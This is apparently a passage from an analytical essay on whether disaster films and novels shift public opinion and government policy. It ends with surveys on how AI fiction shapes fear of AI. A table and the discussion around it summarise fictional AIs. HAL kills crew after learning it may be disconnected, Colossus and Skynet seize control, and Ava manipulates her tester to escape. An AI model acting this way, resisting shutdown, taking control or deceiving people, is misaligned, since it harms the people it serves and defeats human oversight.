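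A ceiling effect does not fully explain these results. Nearly half of the Germans could still have moved up to calling climate change extremely dangerous for humanity, but the total barely changed. Concern about the danger to Germany had more room to rise, and it rose by ten points. People may have regarded climate change as a problem for distant countries until the film showed it striking rich ones, though it shows almost nothing of continental Europe.

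The last difficulty is measuring how the effects change over time. Lowe and colleagues invited willing viewers to discussion groups a month later, and only 11 came. They said their sense of urgency had faded as other concerns took over. One had spent about a month after the horror film *28 Days Later* wondering how to protect the family from zombies, and thought *The Day After Tomorrow* had only the effect that every film has. In Germany, the researchers could match only 101 people to a telephone interview about four weeks later. Neither follow-up was large enough to measure fading reliably, or long enough to detect beliefs that strengthen as people forget their source.

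### A trailer for *A House of Dynamite*

Kathryn Bigelow's nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite*, which reached Netflix on 24 October 2025, follows American officials during the 18 minutes before a single missile of unknown origin hits the country. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, cites survey data as a sign that the film might change public opinion. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

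The data measure responses to the film's two-minute trailer, not to the film itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned the test shortly before the premiere. One thousand Americans watched the trailer and another thousand watched something unrelated. Of those who saw the trailer, 44.9% said nuclear weapons keep people safe, 75.6% wanted a world without them, and 74.3% thought the United States should work to reduce them globally.

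Kimball reports that the trailer group was more opposed to nuclear weapons on these questions, but gives no percentages for the other thousand people, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were. With groups of this size, a gap of about four points would be statistically significant by the usual standard, but it would hardly matter in politics, especially if it disappeared by the next morning.

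Kimball adds that people who see the whole film "will surely feel even more strongly". That may be true, but the trailer test is not evidence for it. A trailer has little plot and no ending, and the studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* suggest that seeing more of a disaster can also give viewers reasons to doubt it. A better test would randomly assign people to watch either *A House of Dynamite* or another thriller and question them again months later.

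The trailer test does have one advantage over the older studies, because it compared people who saw the trailer with people who saw something else at about the same time. If the researchers assigned them at random, existing opinions cannot explain the difference. Streaming makes such experiments more necessary. Americans watched *The Day After* on the same evening, so researchers knew when to interview them. Netflix subscribers watch a film at different times over weeks or months, so no single date separates "before" from "after" for a survey.

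### Why worry did not become a policy

In these studies, films and the publicity around them changed what people paid attention to and how they felt, and got people talking. Activists held vigils and town meetings around *The Day After*, and Physicians for Social Responsibility alone appeared on more than 150 television programmes. Six months later, some high-school students said the film had encouraged them to vote, while another called it a flop that his friends had soon tired of discussing. Opinions about what the government should do changed much less. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze movement was the same before and after the broadcast.

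*The Day After* shows what a nuclear war would do to Kansas, and almost nobody in the debate denied that it would be terrible. They disagreed about how to prevent one. Freeze campaigners thought that more weapons made war more likely, while supporters of deterrence thought that fewer weapons would make it more likely. The film gives no evidence for choosing between these positions, so viewers could keep the one they already held without being apathetic or stubborn.

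An American news programme followed two families in 1983. The Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, saw the film as a slap in the face to anyone complacent about nuclear weapons. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda to make Americans disarm. Both families saw it as a case against deterrence, and neither changed their mind. Overpeck connects their reactions with Celeste Condit's theory that viewers often agree about a programme's message but judge it by the values they already hold.

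Some attitudes close to policy did change in Germany. The share of viewers who agreed that uncertainties in the science were a reason to delay action fell from about 25% to 20%, and the share who thought climate protection expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62% to 71%. Unlike *The Day After*, *The Day After Tomorrow* takes a side on these questions. Its hero is a scientist whose warnings the American vice president rejects because of their cost and uncertainty, and who is soon proved right. Viewers seem to have changed their minds most on the policy question that the plot resolves, though the changes were only a few points and were measured within minutes of their leaving the cinema.

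Even people who want to act may not know what to do. In Norwich, 15% of viewers said after the film that they would like to help but did not know enough about how to, and one participant regretted that it had ended without telling people what they could do. Viewers of *The Day After* came away feeling less able to prevent a war but more inclined to try. The freeze campaign offered them local telephone numbers and meetings to attend, but ABC refused to show one group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Judging by Daniel and colleagues' small sample, much of the anxiety had probably gone by then.

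## How films and novels have moved governments

The audiences of disaster films came away worried, but few wanted a different policy. Fiction can also reach a government directly, when a president or minister watches a film or reads a novel and asks advisers about it. Such stories are popular, but they usually depend on what someone in the room remembered afterwards. It is often easy to show that an official saw or read the work, harder to show that it changed what he thought or asked, and harder still to show that the government would otherwise have decided differently.

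### Le Queux's readers and the German spies

Before the First World War, the British novelist William Le Queux wrote bestsellers about German plots against Britain. The *Daily Mail* serialized *The Invasion of 1910* in 1906, and had the invaders march through towns where it wanted more readers. In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), thousands of German agents are already at work in England. The *Weekly News*, which serialized the book, offered readers £10 for information about foreign spies. People wrote in about suspicious foreigners, and Le Queux passed such letters to his friend James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section.

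In March 1909 the government asked a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence to investigate foreign espionage. Edmonds, its main witness, reported 5 cases of suspected German spying in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. Some came from Le Queux and others from the public. Lord Esher, a sceptical member, asked Edmonds whether the large number of German waiters worried him too. But the subcommittee concluded that Germany undoubtedly had an extensive spy system in Britain. It recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which began work that October and later split into MI5 and MI6.

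The number of reports Edmonds counted depended on how many people were looking for spies as well as on how many spies there were. The £10 reward came too late to explain the jump in 1908, but by then *The Invasion of 1910* and its imitators had spent two years encouraging readers to look for spies. Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorized history, describes a much smaller German effort. The German navy had a few poorly paid agents watching British ports, while the army's intelligence service concentrated on France and Russia.

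Le Queux's novel could influence the subcommittee even if its members knew it was fiction, because his books had probably prompted some of the sightings reported to them. The reports came from many different people, so they seemed to confirm his story independently.

Britain would probably have set up some kind of secret service anyway, because it was competing with Germany to build battleships and the Admiralty wanted agents who could report on German dockyards. The naval rivalry explains the half of the bureau that became MI6 better than the half that hunted spies at home. Without the public's reports, Edmonds would have had little to show the subcommittee.

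### *WarGames* and the first directive on computer security

On 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened, Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into the main computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a world war because he thinks he is playing a game. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, whose family knew the president, later said that he had arranged the screening.

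In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, Kaplan writes that Reagan put down his notes during a White House meeting on 8 June about a new missile and arms talks, and recounted the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the most senior American officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months of studies and meetings led to NSDD-145, a directive Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computer systems throughout the country.

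Parts of this account have independent support. A White House (1983) memorandum lists the members of Congress who met Reagan at 10 a.m. on 8 June. In a 1991 biography, Lou Cannon, a former *Washington Post* correspondent, had already described Reagan telling them the plot. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Kaplan says he relied on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The evidence connecting Vessey's answer to the directive is weaker.

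Government papers show that officials were revising an existing policy. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive by President Carter on protecting telecommunications, according to a CIA routing sheet attached to an early draft of the new directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The group first met on 29 August 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The NSA wrote the draft, which extended the policy to computers. According to the routing sheet, this changed the policy's scope significantly, and the NSA's new role was controversial.

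These dates fit Kaplan's account but don't prove it. The president's question may have started the rewriting, or helped officials add computers to a revision they already wanted. The draft doesn't mention the film, though a directive would be unlikely to cite one. A later draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, bases the policy on the growth of computing and the threat from foreign intelligence services.

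Experts had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and move around inside it. By the end of Carter's presidency, the NSA was setting up a computer security centre. Vessey got his answer quickly because his staff asked Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and knew how each side broke into the other's communications. Latham then drafted the directive.

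Ware had also advised the film's writers, who doubted that a military computer could be reached by telephone. Ware confirmed that it could be, because some officers left a connection open to work from home at weekends. His warning therefore reached Reagan through a film, sixteen years after he first published it.

Congress might have forced a similar policy without Reagan. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee on computer security. But that subcommittee wasn't entirely independent of the film, because its chairman had opened a September 1983 hearing with a clip from it. He also had a real case to discuss, in which Milwaukee teenagers had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear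 laboratory.

Much of the policy did not last. Congress passed a bill that denied the NSA authority over civilian computers, and Kaplan writes that senior officials were shocked to discover the same weaknesses a dozen years later.

### What Reagan took from *The Day After*

Four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In his 1983 diary entry, he wrote that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He added that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. He didn't know whether the film would help the "anti nukes".

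Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the film and other events of autumn 1983 led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. He notes that by early 1984 Reagan was speaking about the Soviet Union in much more peaceful terms. Shortly after Reagan saw the film, his generals briefed him on the probable course of a nuclear war. Reagan wrote that "in several ways the sequence of events parallels those in the ABC movie". This is good evidence that the film stayed in his mind and gave him something to compare the briefing with.

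The diary is much weaker evidence for a change of policy, because in it Reagan endorses the policy he already had. Overpeck finds that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on his foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, believing that they would push the Soviets back into negotiations. In his memoirs he connected the film with his conviction that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Overpeck reports that he ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles. But he had announced the initiative in March 1983, before he saw either film. If *The Day After* influenced his order for faster research, it strengthened his support for a programme that the freeze campaigners opposed.

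Reagan had already reached his view of nuclear war by April 1982, when he declared that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes briefings that year on the American war plan and on what a Soviet attack could do to the United States.

Reagan's change of tone in 1984 has a better-documented cause than the film. In November 1983 Soviet officers feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* quotes Reagan's diary entry for 18 November, which he wrote after officials told him how frightened the Soviets were. He wrote that "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of attacking, and he offered that kind of reassurance in public two months later. He proposed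 nothing new in his October entry about the film.

Craig doesn't claim that the film acted alone. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and a bombing in Beirut had killed 241 American servicemen in October. No one can isolate the film's effect among so many shocks in three months. The arms treaties that followed also depended on a new Soviet leader.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

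Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event* describes a terrorist who releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. Bill Clinton read it, and the *New York Times* reported in 1998 that it had alarmed him enough to ask officials how realistic it was. That April he discussed biological weapons with a group of outside scientists at the White House. In May he announced plans to stockpile vaccines and antibiotics, and in June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million to defend against biological and chemical terrorism.

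Like *WarGames*, the novel led a president to ask about something specialists had worked on for years. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, and investigators found that it had also tried to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted that year to having produced anthrax for use in war. Congress passed a law in 1996 to train American cities for chemical and biological attacks, and in December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Spending on biodefence was therefore likely to rise in 1998 even if Clinton had not read the novel.

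The novel may have affected the speed and size of the increase, or Clinton's personal interest in it. Evidence on those points comes mostly from people around him, who could not know how much he would have asked for if he hadn't read it. A budget proposal from before he read the book would be useful to compare with the June request.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which opened in July 2023, an AI system called the Entity sinks a Russian submarine and escapes everyone's control. Joe Biden watched it at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry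 about".

Reed is the only source for this story, and he didn't claim the film had caused the order. He also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned how software could clone a voice. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May, and on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in America, the White House said it was already developing an executive order. The film could still have made Biden more insistent about the order, but its long provisions on privacy, discrimination and employment had little to do with a rogue machine.

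Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Alarm can lead a president to issue an executive order sooner, but a successor who does not share that alarm can revoke it.

### Would the decisions have come anyway?

*The Day After* made Reagan unhappy and confirmed what he already believed, while *WarGames* gave him a factual question to ask a general. The general could pass it to an official who knew the answer and had a policy to propose. Clinton's question about *The Cobra Event* also went to people who had proposals ready. A film seems most likely to affect a decision by drawing a president's attention to work that specialists have already done.

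This pattern could also arise because people remember only the questions that led somewhere. Kaplan mentions that Vessey had "grown accustomed to such queries" from Reagan. If Vessey had replied that the military's computers were safe, few people would know that Reagan had asked. In The Washington Times (2018), someone who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan called *WarGames* the only one he knew to have influenced the president's thinking in office. Reagan also signed more than 300 national security directives. With that many films and directives, coincidence alone would probably produce a few apparent connections.

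The people who tell these stories have reasons to make them neat. Filmmakers would like to have changed history, and an anecdote about a president watching a film makes a dry directive more interesting. Officials who want a policy may also welcome a film as a way of explaining it. These motives don't make the *WarGames* story false, and the records of the meeting and the working group make it the best supported of the presidential cases. The records are stronger evidence that the film hastened or widened a policy than that the policy would never have existed without it.

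### The Pentagon's answer to *A House of Dynamite*

Officials sometimes try to limit a film's influence. In *A House of Dynamite*, the army fires two interceptors at a missile heading for Chicago. One malfunctions and the other misses, and the defence secretary is furious that a $50 billion system has only about an even chance of working. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025) revealed that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real system, had responded with an internal memo dated 16 October 2025, eight days before the film reached Netflix.

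According to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix’s nuclear war movie ‘A House of Dynamite’*, the Pentagon memo told staff to be ready to "address false assumptions". It disputed the film's cost figure and said that interceptors had been 100% accurate in tests for more than a decade. But a letter to the defence secretary from Senator Markey's office (2025) cited an American Physical Society figure that interceptors had hit their targets 55% of the time in 20 tests since 1999.

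Both figures can be correct. Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, points out that the agency had run only three tests in the previous decade. Grego is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of missile defence. If those three were hits and the overall rate is 55%, the earlier 17 tests produced eight hits, or 47%. The agency could reasonably argue that its current interceptors are better than the early ones. But three successes are too few to establish a high success rate, as the following figures show. They assume that each attempt is independent of the others.

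| True chance that an interceptor hits | Chance of three hits in three tests | Chance that two interceptors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 25% |
| 55% | 17% | 20% |
| 80% | 51% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.3% |

Even if each interceptor had only a 50% chance of success, three tests would all succeed about one time in eight. The film's double failure is plausible at the rate Markey cites, but it would be very unlikely if the interceptors were nearly perfect. A fault shared by both interceptors would make a double failure more likely than the table suggests.

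Grego's larger objection is that none of the tests included realistic countermeasures, such as decoys that look like the warhead. The film's lone missile doesn't seem to carry any either, so it is easier to stop than a competent enemy's attack would be. In that respect the film may be too optimistic about missile defence.

The screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, had interviewed former officials from the White House Situation Room and from the command that controls American nuclear weapons. In Bennett, Fecteau and Bloom's *Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' sparks discussion about nuclear threats*, he says that the Pentagon's disagreement is with the wider community of experts, not with the filmmakers. Anyone can indeed check the coin-toss figure against test records without relying on the film.

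The two sides also drew opposite policy conclusions from the film. According to the memo, the film shows that deterrence can fail and so reinforces the need for active missile defence. RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025) expresses a similar hope that the film will revive interest in better defences. Grego takes it as a warning against relying on missile defence and opposes Golden Dome, the much larger system the Trump administration wants to build. The memo is evidence that officials expected the film to influence people, but it doesn't show that the film changed any decision about missile defence.

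### Fiction written to order

Some governments commission stories for their own planners. In 2019 the French defence ministry announced its Red Team, a group of science-fiction writers and illustrators, to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. They worked with scientists and military officers until 2023. In one scenario, people displaced by climate change form a pirate nation and threaten the French spaceport in South America. In another, citizens live inside digital bubbles that show each group a different reality, which makes it hard to evacuate a city after a biological attack. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. In 2023 the British defence ministry's research laboratory published *Stories from Tomorrow*, a collection of commissioned short stories about new military technologies.

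A commissioned story has some advantages over a film that a president happens to see. Experts can correct it before anyone uses it. Planners can ask for several futures instead of one, and they know that they are reading fiction and why. But the ministry chooses the writers and the subjects, so the stories may mostly cover dangers its officials already take seriously.

Public accounts of the Red Team describe how it worked but don't trace any of its scenarios to a purchase or a change in doctrine. Such a case may be secret. Even if one became public, it would present the same difficulty as the *WarGames* directive, because officers might have bought the equipment anyway. A ministry could find out more by randomly assigning planning teams to receive either the stories or ordinary briefings, and having independent judges compare their plans. It should also ask both groups how likely they think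 each future is, in case the stories inflate officers' estimates, as scenario exercises did with Tetlock's experts.

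## What stories about AI show, and whether they make people fear it

Scenarios commissioned by a ministry reach a few planners, but almost everyone knows a story in which a machine turns against its makers. The word "robot" comes from one of the earliest of these stories, Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt and kill almost all humans. The table compares the play with five well-known films.

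| Work | The machine | What it does | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Artificial factory workers | Revolt against humanity | One human is left alive |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, a computer that runs a spaceship | Kills most of the crew | The last astronaut disconnects it |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | An American defence supercomputer | Takes control of the world to end war | It stays in control |
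| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, a military AI system | Starts a war on humanity and sends a cyborg back in time | The heroine destroys the cyborg |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Intelligent machines | Keep people in a simulated world and use them as a source of energy | The hero wins his fight, but the war goes on |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava, a humanlike robot | Manipulates the programmer who is testing her | She escapes and leaves him locked in |

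These stories are less alike than people may remember. Humans beat the machine in *2001* and *The Terminator*, but they lose in *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *Ex Machina*. The machines also hate humans less often than the genre's reputation suggests. HAL starts killing after it learns that two astronauts may disconnect it, Colossus claims to be saving humanity from war, and Ava wants to get out of a locked house. The clearest example of hatred is Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, who tells a prisoner that humans disgust him.

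Six famous titles are a poor sample of a large genre. Mateo Sanguino (2025), in *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database for films in which AI plays a central part and found 415, about two-thirds of them North American productions or co-productions. Of the 22 he lists as the main ones, 10 feature a robot and 9 a computer system. He also counted words in the titles and plot summaries. "Family" appears 46 times, as often as "artificial intelligence", while "humanity" appears 30 times and "war" 20 times. Even if every "war" came from a different film, fewer than 5% of the films would have the word in their title or summary. These counts suggest that private life is at least as common a subject as battle, but they don't show how often the AI is hostile, because a summary can describe a revolt without calling it a war.

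A Japanese study, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), found a similar variety. It sorted 115 fictional AIs into four types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. In a Hungarian review of research on AI in science fiction, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér (2026) takes this as evidence that critics oversimplify when they call the genre's robots stereotyped.

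### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, sorted more than 300 works about intelligent machines and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain that the hope for immortality is that AI will cure diseases and greatly lengthen life. The matching fear, inhumanity, is that people who extend their lives this way will become more machine than human. The hope for ease is that machines will do the work nobody wants, and the matching fear, obsolescence, is that people whose work machines can do may find that nobody needs them.

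The other two pairs concern pleasure and power. AI could gratify people's desires, for example by being a perfect friend, but people might then prefer its company and become alienated from one another. AI weapons could help a country dominate its enemies, but the weapons might also rise up against their owners.

In all six stories in the table, a machine turns on people. Colossus and Skynet start as defence systems, so their stories exactly follow the path from dominance to uprising, while *R.U.R.* starts from the hope of ease. Other films depict the other fears. In *WALL-E*, robots do everything for humans who have become idle, and in *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

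### What plots favour and what they leave out

A film needs an opponent the audience can see and a conflict that can end in about two hours. A machine with a face is easier to show than software spread across thousands of servers. HAL has only a red lens and a calm voice, but *2001* shows the lens in close-up as if it were an eye. Hatred is a convenient motive because viewers understand it without explanation. A sudden revolt fits into a scene, and Skynet takes only a microsecond to decide to exterminate humanity. If the danger sits in one computer or one cyborg, a few brave people can destroy it before the film ends.

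It is much harder to film gradual dependence. Hospitals, banks and ministries might each hand a few more decisions to software every year because it is cheaper, until nobody remembers how to make those decisions without it. No single day in that process would make a good scene. Ordinary error is also undramatic, since a program that wrongly refuses thousands of loan applications has no intentions and does not fight back. Nor do most of these films spend much time on competing institutions, such as a company that skips safety tests because a rival is about to release its own product. (*Colossus* is a partial exception, because the Soviet Union has built a supercomputer of its own.)

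If Kahneman and Tversky were right that people underrate outcomes that arrive slowly, AI films strengthen a bias their viewers already have. *The Day After Tomorrow* gives some reason to expect this, because it drew German viewers' attention towards sudden cold and away from heat and drought.

Isabella Hermann argues, in a 2023 article that Pintér discusses, that stories about self-aware humanoids cause "socio-technical blindness", in which people overlook the companies and governments that run AI systems. She thinks this distracts from mass surveillance, biased models and the exploitation of workers. She bases her argument on the fiction itself, so it does not show how many viewers are affected. Jennifer Chubb and colleagues interviewed experts, who complained that stories in the media present AI mainly as a threat or a quick fix, and that many other kinds of story are missing. This seems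 to conflict with the variety Osawa and colleagues found, but both findings can be right if the public remembers only a few of the 115 machines.

### Which stories people know and which they fear

In a survey published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put the eight hopes and fears to a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. The 85% who had heard of AI read one statement about each hope or fear and said whether they had come across the idea, how excited or concerned it made them, and how likely it was to come true. The table counts only clear answers, which are those in the three points at either end of a ten-point scale.

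| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
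| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Two of the supposed hopes, dominance and gratification, worried more people than they excited.

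The four best-known ideas were also the four that people thought most likely. The availability heuristic would produce this pattern, because things people have often heard about come to mind easily, and people judge them more likely as a result. But journalists may also write more about developments that really are more likely.

The "uprising" statement describes computers becoming more powerful than people but does not mention a revolt, so the 30% who thought it likely were not all predicting that computers would attack anyone. Similarly, the "obsolescence" statement was meant to be about jobs, but it also mentioned relationships and socialising, which overlap with alienation.

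The survey did not ask what fiction people had read or watched, so it cannot show where their fears came from. It did ask how they would describe AI to a friend in their own words. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14, about 2%, mentioned fiction. The film they named most often was Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title repeats the phrase in the question.

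A Polish survey from May 2023 gives a stronger hint of the films' influence. According to SWPS University, Ipsos interviewed 1,008 people, of whom 48% were concerned about AI taking a human form and 47% about it becoming independent of humans. A human form would add little to the danger of an uncontrollable AI, but it is very common in films.

### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

To find out whether fiction makes people afraid of AI, researchers must at least compare the fears of people who watch a lot of fiction with those of people who watch little. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee made this comparison among 1,541 Americans in 2015, as Pintér describes. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, and about 26% of all participants had a moderate or high level of this fear.

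The correlation was only 0.06, so differences in viewing accounted for less than half of 1% of the variation in fear. If we picked two people at random, the heavier viewer would be the more fearful about 52% of the time. The result was statistically significant because the sample was large enough to detect a very weak link.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found a stronger link on a narrower question. In 2013 they had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who consumed more science fiction were more likely to oppose these weapons, particularly if the survey had first reminded them of the genre. The reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Viewers of frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.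 Watching the films may have changed their views, but people who already distrust military technology may also prefer frightening films about it. And someone can oppose autonomous weapons for legal or moral reasons without being afraid of AI.

Science fiction viewers were more favourable to AI in another American survey, which the University of Delaware carried out in 2020 with 1,900 adults. Among frequent viewers, 67% wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, called this "particularly fascinating" because science fiction films often portray AI negatively.

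Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same people a second time to see whose support for AI had changed. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change in either direction. According to Pintér, it was associated with greater support among people who followed technology news and with less support among people who often discussed technology with others.

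Brewer and colleagues had expected the first of these results. News coverage during the study presented AI as progress more often than as a danger (55% to 33%), and they thought this coverage might make viewers remember friendlier machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. When people described AI in their own words, 13% said it could get out of control, 9% described it as a source of progress, and 11% mentioned science fiction.

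A study by Karim Nader and colleagues, first published in 2022, found that Americans who got information about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times as likely as other Americans to believe that it could take their jobs, and also 1.39 times as likely to believe that it could carry out surveillance. If these figures are ratios of odds, as is usual in this kind of analysis, a belief held by 50% of other people would be held by 58% of this group. Both beliefs are realistic. Police forces and governments were already using AI for surveillance, so on that question people who relied on entertainment were more likely to be right.

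In their systematic review, *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI, but the review does not support such a firm conclusion. The only correlation it reports between viewing and fear is 0.06, from Liang and Lee. Several of the works it covers, including a philosopher's book and a comparison of Chinese and American newspapers, did not survey an audience.

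The review also contains mistakes. It gives the number of its studies as nine in one place and eight in another, and credits Liang and Lee's figure of 26% to a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics. It leaves out the surveys by Young and Carpenter and by Brewer and colleagues, although both fall within the years it covers. Its support for the claim that science fiction makes people fear AI comes mostly from one very weak correlation.

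### Why the surveys disagree

One person can fear robots, oppose autonomous weapons and support developing AI. A fan of *The Terminator*, for example, may want researchers to develop medical AI quickly and governments to ban robot soldiers. The surveys could therefore all be accurate, even though they seem to disagree about whether science fiction turns people against AI.

Science fiction also attracts people who already like technology. Suppose this makes fans 15 points more favourable to AI than other people, and the films make them 3 points less favourable. A survey would then show fans 12 points ahead, the same gap as in the University of Delaware's figures, even though the films had reduced support for AI. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by tracking changes in each person's support. But their study lasted only months, and someone who has watched science fiction for 30 years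 has probably already changed as much as the genre will change them.

People can learn the stories without watching the films. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that the newspaper linked AI with science fiction most often in the early 1990s. Pintér suggests that *Terminator 2*, a great success in 1991, was the reason. If the *Terminator* films equally frightened people who saw them and people who only heard about them, comparing viewers with non-viewers would reveal no effect.

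Comparing people at one moment can also give the opposite result from following a population over time. The National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* gives an example from Pew Research Center surveys. In December 2022, Americans who had heard more about AI were slightly more excited about it, with a correlation of 0.15 across more than 10,000 people. Yet over the years, Americans as a whole had heard more about AI and become more concerned. Similarly, science fiction fans could be the least worried people in a country that decades of science fiction had made more worried.

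Experiments avoid some of these problems, but few researchers have run one with a whole film. The experiment with pictures of Skynet and Ultron found no average effect on support for AI. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini showed films to 128 engineering students in India. Nearly half of the students then thought a technological takeover was realistic, but the researchers had not asked them beforehand. In the evidence so far, people who watch a lot of science fiction differ only slightly in their views of AI from people who watch little, and the difference can go either way. No one yet knows how much the genre has changed what everyone thinks.

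### Detailed bad futures and thin good ones

Surveys can measure how much science fiction people watch, but they are less useful for finding out how people use it when they think. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger examined this in Britain in 2008 with 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. People often mentioned science fiction, but usually as a joke or a quick way to make a point, and seldom as a source of facts. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an "alibi", blaming it for public worries to avoid answering them.

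Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how people use science fiction to think about AI. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They did half the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 students liked science fiction.

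The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad future and a good one involving AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without considering how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most earlier studies had not separated these questions, so they could not show whether someone who described a robot war believed one was coming.

The students easily imagined bad futures. One described a civil war between humans and robots, with everything in flames and the survivors living in smaller civilizations, and said the idea probably came from some film. Others described a dictatorship of machines, or people who no longer had anything useful to do, as in *WALL-E*. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of the students gave a title instead of a description. When an interviewer asked one of them to imagine a negative future,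 she said only "Like the Matrix!" and assumed the interviewer knew the rest.

Most students found it harder to describe a good future. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer, but did not explain how. Many imagined robots that cooked and cleaned, or a house that responded to spoken commands. Comfort was by far the most common theme. Only a few students mentioned a positive example from science fiction, such as *Star Wars* or *Her*. Some described a good future in detail, drawing on their own imagination, news about AI, games, or the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

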